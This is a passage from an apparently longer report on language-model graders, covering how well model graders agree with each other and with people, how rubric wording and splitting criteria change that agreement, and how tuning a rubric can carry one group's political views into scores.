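The models agreed less about facts than the overall figure suggests. When they chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more harmful 91.5% of the time but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. This gap may come from how the cases were selected rather than from accuracy being more subjective than harm. Models that disagree about the facts are likely to choose different winners, so selecting cases with different winners also selects for disagreement about accuracy. Both figures also exclude judgments that changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, which makes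 agreement look higher.

Pan and colleagues found more disagreement among people about the criteria themselves. This may be partly because their participants judged broad qualities such as helpfulness, whereas many of the 87 attributes here are closer to descriptions, such as which answer is more concise.

Cao and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute when choosing a winner. The weights were stable within a model but varied between models. For example, one version of Gemma gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

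A developer who lists criteria in a prompt and asks for one overall verdict leaves these priorities to the grader. When the researchers did this with six criteria, three of four models agreed with the reference labels less often than when a formula combined their separate judgments on each criterion. The fourth model was almost equally accurate with either method. However, the researchers had fitted the formula's weights to similar labels, many of which recorded human preferences, so the higher agreement could mean that the formula had learned those people's biases, as in the admissions study.

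### Editing the rubric for the grader

Developers often judge a language model grader by how well it agrees with people, and revise its rubric to improve that agreement. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested such revisions on student essays and on chatbot answers to instructions in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. People had already scored the essays and answers using the original rubrics, and only the language models received the revised ones.

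The table shows agreement as Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the grader and the people put all the items in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The essay figures are for word choice on one topic, except in the last column, which is for the overall score.

| Task and grader | All criteria in one request | One criterion per request | One per request, with examples and context | One overall score |
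|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.437 |
| Essays, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 | 0.576 |
| Instructions, GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 | 0.536 |
| Instructions, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 | 0.470 |

Splitting a judgment into criteria did not reliably improve agreement with people. For instruction following, both graders agreed with people more on the overall score than on the separate criteria. Huynh and colleagues suggest that counting the share of "yes" answers treats all criteria as equally important, which people may not do when they give an overall score. The added examples and context helped GPT-4o but reduced Llama's agreement in some cases, so a rubric that works with one grader may not work with another.

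Scoring each criterion in a separate request usually worked better than scoring them all together. When one request contained all the criteria, the graders tended to answer "yes" to every question about whether a response had followed its instructions. The researchers suspect a form of confirmation bias, in which early judgments influence later ones. The same effect could let a grader's reaction to a political answer's conclusion influence its scores for accuracy and clarity. Gaebler and colleagues' graders scored most criteria in separate requests, which should reduce this risk.

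Tuning a grader to agree with people makes sense if those people judge by the standard the developer wants. Mu and colleagues, for instance, wanted their grader to apply OpenAI's policy, so they tuned its prompts against 518 replies they had labelled themselves. But if a developer revises a political rubric until the grader matches a mostly liberal or mostly conservative group, that group's views could enter the grader's scores, and inspecting the rubric's weights would not reveal them.
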